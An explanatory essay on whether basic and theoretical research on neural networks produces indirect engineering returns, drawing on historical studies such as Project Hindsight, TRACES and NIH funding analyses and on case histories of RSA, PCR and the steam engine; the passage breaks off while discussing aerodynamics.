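# Indirect engineering returns from theoretical research on neural networks

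## What counts as basic research on neural networks and as an engineering return

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights, which a computer sets by working through examples. Chatbots, image generators and speech recognisers run on such networks. Most research on neural networks aims to make them better at something. A smaller part aims to understand why training works and what a trained network computes internally. The people who do or fund this second kind of research often expect it to improve engineering eventually, much as nineteenth-century physics led to radio. Checking that expectation requires a rough understanding of how a network works and clear definitions of "basic research" and "return".

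### How a network is trained

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) breaks a network's training into four ingredients: an architecture, a dataset, a task and a learning rule.

The architecture is a stack of layers, and each layer is a row of units. A unit multiplies each output of the layer below by a weight, adds the results and applies a simple nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The network's width is the number of units in a layer, and its depth is the number of layers. The units' outputs for a particular input are called activations.

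The task comes down to one number, the loss, which measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the data. Training starts from random weights. The computer runs some examples through the network, works out the loss, and then works out the gradient: for every weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight went up a little. Then it moves all the weights a short way in the direction that lowers the loss, and starts again. In symbols, one step is

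θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

where θ stands for all the weights together, ∇L is the gradient of the loss, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

Suppose a network has a single weight w and makes its prediction by multiplying the input by w. Its one training example has input 2 and correct output 6, so the correct value of w is 3. The loss is the squared error, (2w − 6)². At w = 1, the prediction is 2, the loss is 16 and the gradient is −16. A learning rate of 0.1 moves w to 2.6, and the loss falls to 0.64. A learning rate of 0.01 moves w only to 1.16, and the loss falls to about 13.5. A learning rate of 0.3 moves w past 3 to 5.8, where the loss is about 31, and further steps at that rate increase the loss further.

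Hyperparameters are settings that engineers choose before training, such as the learning rate, the network's width and depth, and the typical size of its random starting weights. Anybody can work out which learning rates are safe for a network with one weight, but nobody can do so for one with billions, so engineers try several values and keep the best. Each try can be expensive on a large network. Simon and colleagues, who are theorists, would like this to change, but they concede that people found today's training methods largely by trial and error and that theory plays little part in daily practice.

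### Attention

Current language models use an architecture called the transformer, whose distinctive part is attention. The model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a vector, which is a list of numbers. Attention moves information from one token to another, whereas an ordinary layer would process each token's vector by itself.

1. The model multiplies each token's vector by three matrices of weights. This gives the token three new vectors: a query, a key and a value.
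2. To update a given token, the model compares its query with its own key and the key of every earlier token. The comparison is a dot product (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up), which the model divides by √d, where d is the length of the key. The result is a score.
3. A function called softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to one. A token with score s gets the share e^s divided by the sum of e^s over all the tokens in play. If there are only two tokens, with scores 2 and 0, their shares are about 0.88 and 0.12.
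4. The model averages the value vectors using those shares, multiplies the average by one more matrix and adds the result to the token's vector.

One set of these matrices is an attention head. A layer runs many heads in parallel, then puts each token's vector through a small network of the kind described above. The model repeats this in each layer, then converts the last token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. The loss is low when the model gave a high probability to the token that actually came next.

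Nobody specifies what an attention head should do. Training sets its matrices by gradient steps, as it does the network's other weights. Engineers can therefore build, train and sell a transformer without knowing what most of its heads do. Every head also adds computation, and doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of attention scores each head computes.

### Theory and interpretability

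Two groups of researchers try to understand these systems, and they take different approaches. One works on deep learning theory, which uses mathematics to explain or predict how networks train and perform. One of its questions concerns the curvature of the loss (how fast its slope changes). In the one-weight example, the curvature is always 8, and training blows up once the learning rate η passes 2 divided by the curvature, or 0.25. In a typical real network, if every step uses the whole data set, the curvature climbs during training until it reaches about 2/η, then hovers there, at the edge of blowing up. Theorists can explain fairly well why it stops climbing, but according to Simon and colleagues, why it climbs in the first place is still an open question for realistic networks.

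Interpretability is the study of what trained networks compute internally, and mechanistic interpretability is the search for the mechanisms behind those computations. A typical question is which attention heads in a language model let it continue a pattern from earlier in the text, and what each contributes. Simon and colleagues compare theory to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology. The comparison is fair for now, since interpretability is still mostly qualitative and depends a good deal on human judgement, while theory deals in quantities too coarse to have much to do with meaning.

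Work in either field is not necessarily basic research. For example, someone who studies a model's activations to detect lying has a practical use in mind.

### Basic, applied and use-inspired research

Government statisticians sort research by the definitions in the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*. Basic research seeks new knowledge of the foundations of phenomena "without any particular application or use in view". Applied research also seeks new knowledge, but for a specific practical aim. Experimental development draws on existing knowledge to make or improve products and processes. These distinctions depend on the researchers' intentions, which are hard to verify.

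The idea that these activities form a sequence goes back to Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran American wartime research, and his 1945 report to the President, *Science, the Endless Frontier* (reissued by the National Science Foundation, 2023). Bush wrote that basic research is "performed without thought of practical ends" and produces general knowledge, which helps with many practical problems but doesn't completely solve any of them. In his account, applied research then supplies the complete answers. He called basic research "scientific capital" and "the pacemaker of technological progress", and argued that the government had to pay for it because industry would not.

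Later readers turned this into the linear model, in which basic research leads to applied research, then to development, and then to products. But there are two claims in Bush's report, and they can come apart. One is modest: some fraction of basic projects will turn out to be very useful, though nobody can predict which. The other is that new technology has to draw on a fund of basic knowledge in the first place. The modest claim could be true of neural networks even if engineers found nearly everything important by tinkering. The OECD now warns that the order of its three categories implies no sequence, and Martin and Tang (2007), in *The benefits from publicly funded research*, call the linear model seriously misleading. (Economists and historians have tested it against the record of actual inventions, a subject of its own.)

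Six years before Bush, Abraham Flexner, the founding director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, argued for research driven by curiosity. In *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge*, Flexner (1939) recalls asking George Eastman, of Kodak, whom he considered the most useful worker in science. Eastman named Marconi, for radio. Flexner answered that Marconi's share was practically negligible and that "Marconi was inevitable" after the work of James Clerk Maxwell and Heinrich Hertz. Maxwell had worked out the theory of electromagnetic waves in 1865, and Hertz had detected the waves in 1887 and 1888, neither with a practical use in mind.

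Flexner admitted that free inquiry wastes money, denied that eventual usefulness was its justification, and granted that practical difficulties sometimes prompt theoretical work. Some of his examples don't show practical benefits coming from free inquiry. The mathematicians who invented probability theory were trying to rationalise gambling. Dry spinning of rayon began when the water supply failed in a French factory and the workmen noticed that the process ran better without it, a lucky discovery that did not come from basic research. The physicist Robbert Dijkgraaf, in Quanta Magazine's *The Uselessness of Useful Knowledge*, suggested that knowledge can also flow "uphill", from working machines to theory, and that neural networks may be an example.

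Donald Stokes, a political scientist, thought the problem was picturing research as a single line with basic research at one end and applied research at the other. Louis Pasteur wanted to understand microbes at the most fundamental level, and he also wanted to stop wine from spoiling and people from dying of rabies. In *Completing the Bush Model*, Stokes points out that Pasteur therefore belongs at both ends of the line, not in the middle. Stokes, who set out the argument at length in a 1997 book, instead asked two separate questions about any piece of research, which gave him a table with four cells.

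| | Use is not a motive | Use is a motive |
|---|---|---|
| **Seeks fundamental understanding** | Pure basic research (Niels Bohr, the structure of the atom) | Use-inspired basic research (Pasteur) |
| **Does not seek it** | Stokes gave this cell no name, but noted that it is "not empty" | Pure applied research (Thomas Edison, electric lighting) |

Research in Edison's cell can miss important discoveries, as Stokes illustrated with an anecdote. Edison once heated a filament in a vacuum, saw an effect that pointed to the electron, recorded it in a notebook and went back to lighting. Stokes also stressed how much science explains things that exist only because engineers made them. Irving Langmuir won a Nobel Prize for work on surface physics first observed in General Electric's components, and the same work gave the company valuable patents. Every study of an artificial neural network is like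 Langmuir's work in this respect, because it studies something people built.

It makes more sense to place research on neural networks in the table project by project than as a whole. The economist Sönmez (2023), in *Minimalist Market Design*, puts all research on artificial intelligence in Edison's cell. That fits most product work, but Simon and colleagues belong in Pasteur's cell because they want a fundamental theory and also want it to reduce hyperparameter tuning and guide the design of data sets. Even when projects are sorted individually, a paper's stated motive is weak evidence of where it belongs. Simon and colleagues warn newcomers that they will feel pressure to tack an engineering benefit onto a scientific paper and advise them to resist, but presumably some researchers give in.

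### How understanding reaches engineering

An engineering return is a measurable gain in building, training, running or checking a network, such as lower costs, higher accuracy or a detected fault. The return is indirect if the original research was not aimed at it. Understanding networks can produce such gains in at least five ways.

Most straightforwardly, knowledge can replace trial and error, as when a formula gives the right learning rate. Simon and colleagues' best example is the maximal update parametrization, a set of rules for scaling starting weights and learning rates with width. It lets engineers tune a narrow network, which takes less compute, and reuse the settings on a wide one. Knowledge can also supply a design, such as a new optimizer (the procedure that turns gradients into changes of the weights). It can reveal a fault, as when someone who only wants to know how a model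 recognises tumours discovers that it relies on the hospital's label on the scan. Or it can give engineers a measuring tool. For instance, the theory of very wide networks led to methods for estimating which training examples were responsible for a given output.

The fifth route is the training of people, which citation counts miss. Bush noted that many leaders of the wartime radar effort had spent the years before the war exploring the atomic nucleus. Their training, rather than their papers on the nucleus, helped them build radar. Martin and Tang list the supply of skilled graduates and researchers as one of seven channels through which publicly funded research produces economic and social benefits. They argue that the unwritten know-how people carry with them matters as much as published findings.

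### Three credit questions

When a company cuts its training costs, it is hard to show how much of the saving is due to a particular theorem. Martin and Tang discuss this as the "attribution problem". We would need to know how much of the benefit comes from a given innovation, how much of the innovation comes from a given technology, and how much of the technology comes from a particular piece of research, and the uncertainty grows at each step. The problem is more manageable if we ask whether the use was unforeseen, whether the engineers drew on the finding, and whether they would have reached the same result without it.

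Flexner's radio story does well on the first two. Flexner applied the third only to Marconi. Somebody else might have built a radio once Hertz had found the waves, but somebody might also have found the waves without Maxwell's work. The timing of the count matters too, because an early one includes only the quick returns. In 1880, fifteen years after Maxwell's calculations, it would not have included radio.

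In an invented case, a mathematician wonders why networks learn common patterns before rare ones. She proves that, in a simplified network, the number of steps needed to learn a pattern is inversely proportional to how often the pattern appears in the data. Three years later, a company that trains translation models starts showing them rare words more often early in training, and its monthly training bill falls by 15%, from $2 million to $1.7 million.

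If she never mentions costs in her paper or notes, the use was unforeseen. But if she promised cheaper translation in her grant application, the saving is still an engineering return, though not an indirect one, and her work was use-inspired.

A citation in the company's write-up is weak evidence that the engineers used the finding, since people often add citations afterwards. It would be much stronger evidence if the engineers had calculated their schedule from her formula, or had discussed the formula before their first test.

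The theorem's return depends on whether the company would have found the schedule without it. If a rival firm whose staff had never come across the theorem found the same schedule by trial and error four months later, the theorem probably brought the saving forward by about four months. That is worth $1.2 million to the first company, and the theorem should not be credited with all the savings from then on. But if the rival's engineers had learned the schedule from someone at a conference, their success is not evidence of what would have happened without her work.

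## What studies of past inventions found about basic research

Since the 1960s, researchers have tried several times to measure how much practical inventions owe to basic research, usually because a government was deciding how much of it to fund. The early studies traced a few inventions back to the ideas behind them and reached nearly opposite conclusions. More recent ones follow millions of citations from patents to scientific papers, or examine what happens when a field gets more grant money than expected. The studies cover missiles, contraceptives and drugs rather than neural networks, but assigning credit to research raises the same problems in both cases.

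### Project Hindsight

In 1965 the US Department of Defense set out to learn what it had gained from its research spending, which came to about $10 billion between 1945 and 1963. Colonel Raymond Isenson, who ran the project, reported the full results in *Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969).

Teams of military scientists and engineers examined 20 recent weapons and pieces of equipment, among them the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a cargo plane, a navigation satellite and a howitzer. Where they could, they compared each one with the older system that did roughly the same job and listed what was new. They asked the engineers who had used a new component where it came from, then asked that source the same question, and continued until they found whoever had the original idea. The teams recorded an "event" each time somebody had come up with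 a new idea and tested it. A howitzer that was light enough for a helicopter to carry and had 40% more range took five to seven events, including a better steel and a way of welding aluminium. The step from the first Minuteman missile to the second took about 50.

The teams documented 710 events. They classed 91% as technology, which included new materials and first demonstrations that a device could do a job, and 9% as science. Chalmers Sherwin, the Pentagon official who oversaw the project, published the results with Isenson in the journal *Science* in 1967. They reported that only 0.3% of the events, or about two, came from undirected science, meaning research outside any programme with a practical mission. A recognised defence need motivated nearly 95% of the events.

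Despite these poor results for basic research, Sherwin and Isenson wrote that their findings cast no doubt on the value of undirected science over 50 years or more. Even highly applied research often took five to ten years to be used in a weapon, so they were not surprised that isolated pieces of undirected science were seldom used in one within 20. They thought undirected science mostly reaches technology after other people have condensed it into a settled general theory, or into handbooks, textbooks and university courses.

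Isenson could trace fewer than 16% of the technology events to science done after 1935. The rest applied nineteenth-century theory, came out of empirical work or needed no scientific explanation. Engineers constantly used results such as Ohm's law, but took them from textbooks rather than research papers. More than 90% of the people behind the events had degrees in science or engineering, and Isenson thought their education was a major benefit of undirected research.

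Recent science had given engineers a fundamentally different way of reaching their goal in only two cases: solid-state electronics, including the transistor, and the thermal battery. More often, scientists explained a process that engineers were already using, which helped them improve it. Much of deep learning theory aims to give the same kind of explanation.

Each team had about three months per system, and Isenson estimated that the 710 events were between a third and a half of those that a more thorough search would have found.

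### TRACES

Many scientists wrote angry letters to *Science* about the Hindsight results. The National Science Foundation, the government's main funder of basic research outside medicine, commissioned its own study, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968).

The researchers picked five innovations: the contraceptive pill, the video tape recorder, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (ceramic materials that early computers used for memory) and matrix isolation (a way of trapping unstable molecules in a frozen gas to study them). They traced each one back as far as they could, in some cases to the 1850s. Their history of ferrites starts with crystal chemistry in 1895, continues through work on telecommunications, ceramics and the theory of magnetism, and ends in the early 1950s, when computer makers began using the materials.

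About 70% of the events were nonmission research, which the researchers defined as a search for knowledge without special regard for its application. The other 30% were mission-oriented research or development. Nonmission research peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation. Twenty years before the innovation, 70% of the nonmission events had happened, compared with 38% of the mission-oriented ones. Ten years before it, the figures were 85% and 62%.

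The National Science Foundation concluded that all five innovations originated in nonmission research. The histories were more complicated than the linear model this conclusion suggests. In some of them, mission-oriented work prompted later nonmission research that turned out to be crucial.

### Why the counts disagree

The usual explanation is that Isenson's teams didn't look back far enough. They generally went back only to 1945 for technology and to 1935 for science, so they missed earlier work.

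The TRACES timings allow a rough check on how much the 20-year window matters. Suppose there are 100 events, 70 of them nonmission, and we exclude those that happened more than 20 years before the innovation. About 21 nonmission events remain, and if the other 30 events follow the mission-oriented pattern, about 19 of those remain. The nonmission share falls from 70% to roughly half, which is still far above 0.3%, so most of the disagreement must come from something other than the window.

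The choice of cases probably matters more. Comparing a weapon with its predecessor leaves out whatever they share, and Sherwin acknowledged that the project did not analyse this common base. Similarly, a comparison of this year's language model with last year's would show no contribution from calculus, because both depend on it equally. The TRACES cases, by contrast, were new kinds of invention. Two of the five, the electron microscope and matrix isolation, are tools for doing science, so we would expect basic research to have played a large part in them.

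The TRACES researchers also stopped counting when the innovation appeared, so they left out the years of improvement that followed, which can involve a lot of engineering. For the second Minuteman, about 60% of the events happened after engineering development had begun.

The two groups also defined basic research differently. If a physicist studied crystals out of curiosity but within a programme coordinated by a defence agency, Isenson could count the work as directed, while the TRACES researchers, who classified research by motive, could count it as nonmission. Each TRACES team also classified its own events. Both sponsors got results that suited them. Isenson concluded that the Pentagon's directed programmes worked, and the TRACES researchers concluded that the kind of research the National Science Foundation funded was needed. This doesn't prove bias, but the studies involved many judgement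 calls, and the researchers knew who was funding them.

The Hindsight count gave every event the same weight, so the transistor counted as much as a welding technique. Isenson defended this by arguing that a transistor would have been of little use in a missile's guidance computer if the capacitors had been large and leaky, the transformers had needed huge iron cores and the power had come from lead batteries. The missile needed every one of the advances, so he considered them about equally important within that missile.

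This argument shows that each advance was necessary, but not that each deserves the same credit. Suppose a guidance computer needs ten advances. Engineers could have replaced any of nine of them within a year, while the tenth would have taken 15 years to come about in some other way. Losing the tenth would have delayed the computer far longer than losing any of the others, but a simple count gives it only a tenth of the credit. The transistor was also used in many systems besides the one under discussion, and Isenson himself listed transistor technology among four groups of scientific events that stood out because so many systems relied on them. He also conceded that a study of the first atomic bomb would have looked different, since a small number of events involving Einstein, Fermi and a few other physicists apparently accounted for it.

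Hindsight is therefore decent evidence that improving an existing kind of machine takes many small, directed advances, but poor evidence about where new kinds of machine come from. TRACES addresses that question, though with five hand-picked cases.

### Comroe and Dripps on medicine

The Hindsight findings helped make contract research with definite goals fashionable in Washington, beyond the Pentagon. In 1966 President Lyndon Johnson said of basic research that "the time has come to zero in on the targets". Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps, two American medical researchers, thought it was a mistake to apply lessons from weapons to medicine, and in 1976 they published their own study in *Science*.

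*From Bedside to Bench* (Grant, Green and Mason, 2003) describes how Comroe and Dripps traced the research behind the ten clinical advances they identified as most important in heart and lung medicine. With the help of experts, they selected and classified the key articles in the scientific literature behind each advance. They found that 41% of the articles essential to a later advance had no clinical orientation at the time of the research, and that 62% of the key articles reported basic research.

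Under the OECD's definition, the second figure could not be higher than the first, so Comroe and Dripps must have used "basic" more broadly. If both percentages cover the same set of articles, at least 21% of the articles were both basic and clinically oriented, which puts them in Pasteur's cell of Stokes's table. At most 41% of the articles, rather than 62%, had no practical aim.

More seriously, nobody has managed to reproduce the result. In 1987 Richard Smith, who later edited the *BMJ*, called the original study unscientific and asked for bigger and better ones. Grant and colleagues tried to repeat it on the intensive care of newborn babies but gave up, concluding that the published method was not repeatable, reliable or valid. They then developed a different method. They chose five major advances through a Delphi survey, in which experts answer questionnaires over several rounds, and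 used publication databases to describe the research behind each. Depending on the advance, between 2% and 21% of that research was basic, with a lag of about 17 years.

Grant and colleagues warn against reading too much into these figures, which depend on how they searched the databases and where they drew the line between basic and clinical research. They also studied a different branch of medicine from Comroe and Dripps. Their result is a good reason to stop quoting the 62% figure, but quoting 2% to 21% instead would be a mistake. Grant and colleagues note that people often cited Comroe and Dripps to support giving basic research a larger share of funding. British research councils had raised the basic share of their civil research spending from 42% to 61% over the 1990s.

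### Linking millions of papers to patents

In 2017, the economists Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones avoided hand-picking cases by using the full set of nearly 5 million US patents from 1976 to 2015 and 32 million scientific papers from 1945 to 2013. Northwestern University's Kellogg School, where they worked, described the project in *The Surprisingly Short Journey from Ivory Tower to Patent Office* (2017).

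Patents cite earlier patents and sometimes scientific papers, while papers cite other papers. Ahmadpoor and Jones joined all these citations into one network and measured how far each item was from the border between science and invention:

- A paper that a patent cites directly has a distance of 1.
- A paper that no patent cites, but that a distance-1 paper cites, has a distance of 2, and so on.
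- On the other side, a patent that cites a paper has a distance of 1, and a patent that only cites such a patent has a distance of 2.

Suppose a mathematician proves a theorem about random matrices. An engineer cites it in a paper on removing noise from signals, and a company cites the engineer's paper in a patent for a modem. The engineer's paper is at distance 1 from the patent, and the theorem is at distance 2. If there are several routes of citations, the distance is measured along the shortest one.

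Of the papers with at least one citation, 80% connected to a later patent. 61% of patents connected back to a paper, and the other 39% connected back only to other patents. Jones had not expected such a high share of papers to connect to patents.

The distance between patents and papers varied widely by field. Patents in computer science, nanotechnology and biomaterials were the most likely to cite papers directly, while patents for items such as locks and envelopes were the least likely. Among the sciences, mathematics was the furthest from invention, since patents hardly ever cited it directly, though it had substantial indirect links. Neural network research falls at both ends of this range, because the engineering belongs to computer science and much of the theory is mathematics.

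When a patent cited a paper directly, the patent application came about six years after the paper on average. Indirect connections typically took up to 20 years. Jones concluded that discoveries become useful within a couple of decades rather than in 50 or 100 years, a much shorter timescale than Sherwin's. But measuring delays by citations is bound to make them look short, because by the time a good discovery is 50 years old, it has usually passed into textbooks and people no longer cite the original paper.

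The 80% figure covers every kind of cited paper, including a great many that engineers and doctors wrote with a use in mind, so it doesn't measure basic research alone. Long chains of citations are also weaker evidence than short ones. If only one citation in four reflects a real intellectual debt, and the citations are independent, the chance that all three links in a given chain are real is one in 64, though a paper may have many chains leading from it, which improves its odds. The figure rules out the idea that most science has no connection to industry, but it doesn't measure how many inventions depended on the science.

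Ahmadpoor and Jones found that papers that patents cited directly were four times as likely as others to be among the most cited in their fields. Patents that cited papers directly were 52% more likely to become highly cited, and their owners were more likely to keep paying to renew them. The first result is the reverse of what we would expect if basic and applied research were opposite ends of a line, since the papers closest to industry would then matter less to other scientists. Jones compared the scientists who wrote these papers to Pasteur. Fame could explain part of the result, because a patent lawyer looking for a reference is more likely to find a well-known paper.

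Universities and other nonprofit institutions produced nearly 80% of the papers that patents cited directly, while companies owned most of the patents that cited them. This pattern fits Vannevar Bush's case for public funding.

### Grants that landed by luck

A citation network can't show what would have happened without the research. Governments also tend to fund fields that look promising, and companies file patents in those fields for the same reason, so funding and patents would rise together even if the funding had no effect. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, avoided this problem in their study of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest single funder of biomedical research.

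The NIH consists of 27 institutes and centres, most of which cover a disease or a part of the body. About 180 committees, rather than the institutes, judge the science. Each committee covers a scientific topic, such as cell signalling, and scores applications that bear on many diseases. Each institute then funds its applications in order of their rank until its budget runs out. Applications just above the cutoff therefore get funded even though they are hardly better than those just below it.

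Azoulay and colleagues divided the funding by disease, scientific topic and year, and looked at the applications close to the cutoff in each combination. On average, half of these should succeed. Suppose there are ten borderline applications on cell signalling in cancer in one year, each for $2 million. If seven succeed instead of the expected five, the area receives a windfall of $4 million that is unrelated to how promising it is. The economists could then see whether areas with windfalls went on to produce more patents.

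An extra $10 million in NIH funding led to 2.7 additional patents by private firms, or about one for every two or three grants. On that estimate, the $4 million windfall would produce about one extra patent. To test whether public money simply replaced research that companies would have done anyway, the economists counted all related private patents in an area, including those that didn't cite NIH-funded work, and found that the total still rose.

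This is much better evidence than any of the earlier studies offer on the third credit question, whether engineers would have made the inventions anyway. It applies only to small changes in funding, though, not to having no NIH at all.

Azoulay and colleagues also traced each grant through the papers it supported to the patents that cited those papers. Half of these patents concerned a different disease from the one the grant was meant to address. Earlier economists had mostly looked for results within the same disease, so they missed almost half of the effect.

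That half is probably the best available number for indirect returns in any field, but a grant's label doesn't necessarily match what the scientist expected. A cell biologist with money from the National Cancer Institute may know that the work also bears on diabetes. It is also unclear whether basic research has an advantage here. In a separate study, three of the same economists compared basic and applied NIH grants and found no significant difference in how often the two types helped to generate patents.

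### What the research is worth

Patent counts do not measure the return on investment in research. Economists distinguish between the private return, which goes to whoever owns the result, and the social return, which also includes the benefits to everyone else. Public funding is supposed to be justified by the social return, which is harder to measure.

Isenson hoped to produce an index comparing the value of military research with its cost, but the project never did. One advance might be used in many weapons, so its cost would have to be divided among them. There was also no obvious way to divide a weapon's value among the advances in it, because they worked only in combination.

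The NIH result of 2.7 extra patents per $10 million means that each one costs the public about $3.7 million. If those patents were the only benefit of the funding, the average one would have to be worth at least that much to society to justify the spending. But the funding also trains scientists and supports discoveries that doctors can use without any patent, and a few patents are worth a great deal while most are worth little.

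In *Revisiting the Private Value of Scientific Inventions*, Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2024) examined whether patents that cite scientific papers are worth more to the companies that own them. Economists can estimate a patent's value from how its owner's share price moves in the days around the grant. The standard version of this method assumes that all of a firm's patents in a given year come from the same distribution of values. This assumption pushes the estimates for science-based and other patents closer together, which may be why earlier comparisons gave mixed results. When Arora and colleagues allowed the two groups to have different distributions, the science-based patents were consistently worth more on average.

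It is unclear whether science-based patents are worth more to companies because the inventions are better or because the patents give stronger protection. Private value can also differ from social value. A patent that lets a company take customers from a rival may be worth a lot to the company and very little to the public, while a theorem that anyone may use for free has no owner whose share price could rise. There is some evidence that science-based inventions spread further. Arora and colleagues found that patents on them attracted more citations from later patents, and were more likely to change hands, than other patents of the same estimated value.

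### What patent citations cannot show

The large studies all rely on patent citations, whose legal purpose is to distinguish what is new in an invention from what isn't. Applicants have no duty to record where they got their ideas, and patent examiners add a large share of the references to earlier patents. However, Azoulay and colleagues point out that references to scientific articles are less likely to come from examiners and match inventors' own accounts better.

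Patent counts leave out inventions that were never patented. This is a modest problem for drugs, because pharmaceutical companies depend on patents, but it could be a serious one for neural networks. One company may read a theoretical paper, change its learning rates and keep the change secret, while another may publish its improved training method for anyone to use. If neither applies for a patent, the count will omit both savings, however large they are.

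Patent citations also miss nearly everything that engineers learned from textbooks and courses, the route that Sherwin thought mattered most for undirected science.

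## Whether theory or working machines came first

Histories of single inventions can show what an inventor learned from a textbook or a colleague, which patent citations miss. In some of these histories the theoretical or basic research came first, and in others the working machine did. Mathematicians proved the theorem behind RSA encryption two centuries before anybody needed it, and a biologist found the bacterium behind PCR, a standard method of copying DNA, 17 years before the method existed. But steam engines ran for more than a century before physicists explained them, and the Wright brothers flew before anyone had a usable theory of wings.

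### Number theory and public-key encryption

In 1640 Pierre de Fermat stated a rule about the remainders that powers of whole numbers leave when you divide them by a prime. Leonhard Euler published a more general version in 1763. Neither man had an application in mind, and in 1940 the mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote that nobody had yet found a use for number theory in war.

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages had to agree on a secret key first. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed giving everyone two keys, a public one for encrypting messages and a private one for decrypting them. They had a way for strangers to agree on a secret key over an open line, but no working two-key system. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at MIT, found one in 1977 after months of failed attempts, and it became known as RSA.

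A toy version uses the primes 3 and 11, whose product is 33. The public key is the pair 33 and 3. To send the number 4, you cube it to get 64, divide by 33 and send the remainder, 31. The receiver, whose private key is 7, raises 31 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, the original message. This works because, by Euler's theorem, the remainders of a number's powers repeat every (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20 steps. Cubing and then taking the seventh power gives the 21st power, which is one step past a full cycle. Anyone who can split 33 into 3 and 11 can work out the private key, so real keys use primes with hundreds of digits.

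The theorem guarantees that the receiver gets the message back, but not that a spy can't read it. For secrecy, the inventors relied on the fact that nobody had found a fast way to factor large numbers.

This case does well on all three credit questions. Fermat and Euler could not have foreseen the use, and the RSA inventors explicitly used Fermat and Euler's result, citing a textbook for it. The history of GCHQ, the British intelligence agency, gives some evidence of what would have happened without number theory. James Ellis had thought of public-key encryption there by 1970, but he and his colleagues could not find a way to do it. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a new recruit who had studied number theory, heard about the problem and quickly came up with essentially the RSA scheme, which GCHQ kept secret until 1997. Number theory seems to have been what Ellis and his colleagues lacked, though this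 is only one case.

Encryption as a whole is much older than its theory. In the 2018 blog post *Looking for car keys under the streetlight*, a teacher of cryptography compares the field before Claude Shannon, Diffie and Hellman to alchemy.

### Heat-loving bacteria and PCR

In the summer of 1966 the microbiologist Thomas Brock and an undergraduate, Hudson Freeze, collected bacteria from the hot springs of Yellowstone National Park, on a grant from the National Science Foundation. Brock wanted a simple natural system for studying how microbes live. "Everything I ever did was basic," he said later, in Devitt's *Decades on, bacterium's discovery feted as paragon of basic science* (2013). One of their samples contained an unknown species. Brock and Freeze (1969), in *Thermus aquaticus gen. n. and sp. n., a Nonsporulating Extreme Thermophile*, reported that it grew best at 70°C, and they put a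 culture in a public collection. Freeze recalled in Nautilus' *From a Pink Squiggle to the Human Genome Project* (2016) that people from Procter & Gamble came to see whether the organism had any use, perhaps in detergent, but nothing seems to have come of the visit.

Chien, Edgar and Trela then purified the bacterium's polymerase, the enzyme that copies its DNA, and found that it worked best at 80°C (*Deoxyribonucleic acid polymerase from the extreme thermophile Thermus aquaticus*, 1976).

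The copying method came from somewhere else entirely. Kary Mullis was a chemist at Cetus, a Californian biotechnology company, where he made short strands of DNA for other people's experiments. He had also been writing computer programs that fed each result back in as the next input, so he knew how fast repeated doubling grows. In April 1983, on a night drive, he put the two together. The polymerase chain reaction, or PCR, repeats three steps:

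1. Heat the DNA until its two strands separate.
2. Cool it so that short strands, called primers, attach at either end of the stretch to be copied.
3. Let a polymerase build the missing half of each strand.

Each round doubles the number of copies, so 30 rounds turn one molecule into about a billion. *The effects of business practices, licensing, and intellectual property on development* (Fore, Wiechers and Cook-Deegan, 2006) reports that Mullis's first two experiments failed and the method first worked that December. His managers worried that it would distract the company from its main business.

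The first published version of PCR, in 1985, used a polymerase from the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Heating destroyed the enzyme, so somebody had to open every tube and add more in every round. The Cetus team looked for an enzyme that could survive the heat and found one in the culture Brock and Freeze had deposited. After that, a machine could run the whole process by changing the temperature. PCR earned about $2 billion in royalties.

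PCR already worked, though badly, before basic research on hot springs supplied a much better enzyme for it, although people often say that curiosity about hot springs led to PCR itself. Yellowstone may not have been the only place to get such an enzyme. *DNA polymerases as useful reagents for biotechnology* (Ishino and Ishino, 2014) mentions that a Japanese institute had reported a similar one from a related bacterium in 1974. Cetus might have lost some months or a few years without Brock, but it would not have known where to look if nobody had studied life in hot water.

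### The steam engine and thermodynamics

Thomas Newcomen, an English ironmonger, built his first successful engine in 1712 to pump water out of a mine. Steam filled a cylinder, a jet of cold water condensed it, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston into the partial vacuum. Scientists had understood air pressure since the 1640s, and the physicist Denis Papin had made a small piston of this type in 1690. Historians don't know how much of this Newcomen knew, but nobody at the time had a theory of how heat becomes work.

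In the winter of 1763 the University of Glasgow gave James Watt, its instrument maker, a model Newcomen engine to repair. He measured how much steam the engine used and found that most of the steam went into reheating the cylinder after each jet of cold water. In 1765 he thought of condensing the steam in a separate vessel so the cylinder could stay hot. By the 1840s engineers in Cornwall were getting several times as much work from a ton of coal as Watt had, still mostly by building engines and comparing them.

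The theory began with Sadi Carnot, a French military engineer, in 1824. Carnot imagined a perfect engine with no friction or leaks and asked how much work it could get out of heat. Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson (later Lord Kelvin) turned his answer into the laws of thermodynamics around 1850. For any engine that takes in heat at temperature T_hot and gives it off at T_cold, measured from absolute zero, the largest share of the heat that can become work is

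1 − T_cold / T_hot

An engine with a boiler at 150°C (423 K) and a condenser at 40°C (313 K) can turn at most 26% of its heat into work, regardless of workmanship or fluid. Nobody could have found this limit by tinkering. It meant that inventors who hoped to beat steam simply by boiling ether or alcohol at the same temperatures were wasting their time, and that the better approach was to run engines hotter.

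Rudolf Diesel learned the theory as a student in Munich and set out to build an engine close to Carnot's ideal. His original design was impractical, and he spent four years changing it. But in 1897 his engine turned about 26% of its fuel's energy into work, much more than the steam engines of the day did.

### The aeroplane and aerodynamics

By 1900 physicists had known the equations of fluid flow for half a century but could not solve them for a wing. When they left out friction to simplify the equations, they got the absurd result that a body moving steadily through air meets no resistance. Lord Kelvin, one of the leading physicists of the time, wrote in 1896 that he had no faith in any kind of flight except ballooning.

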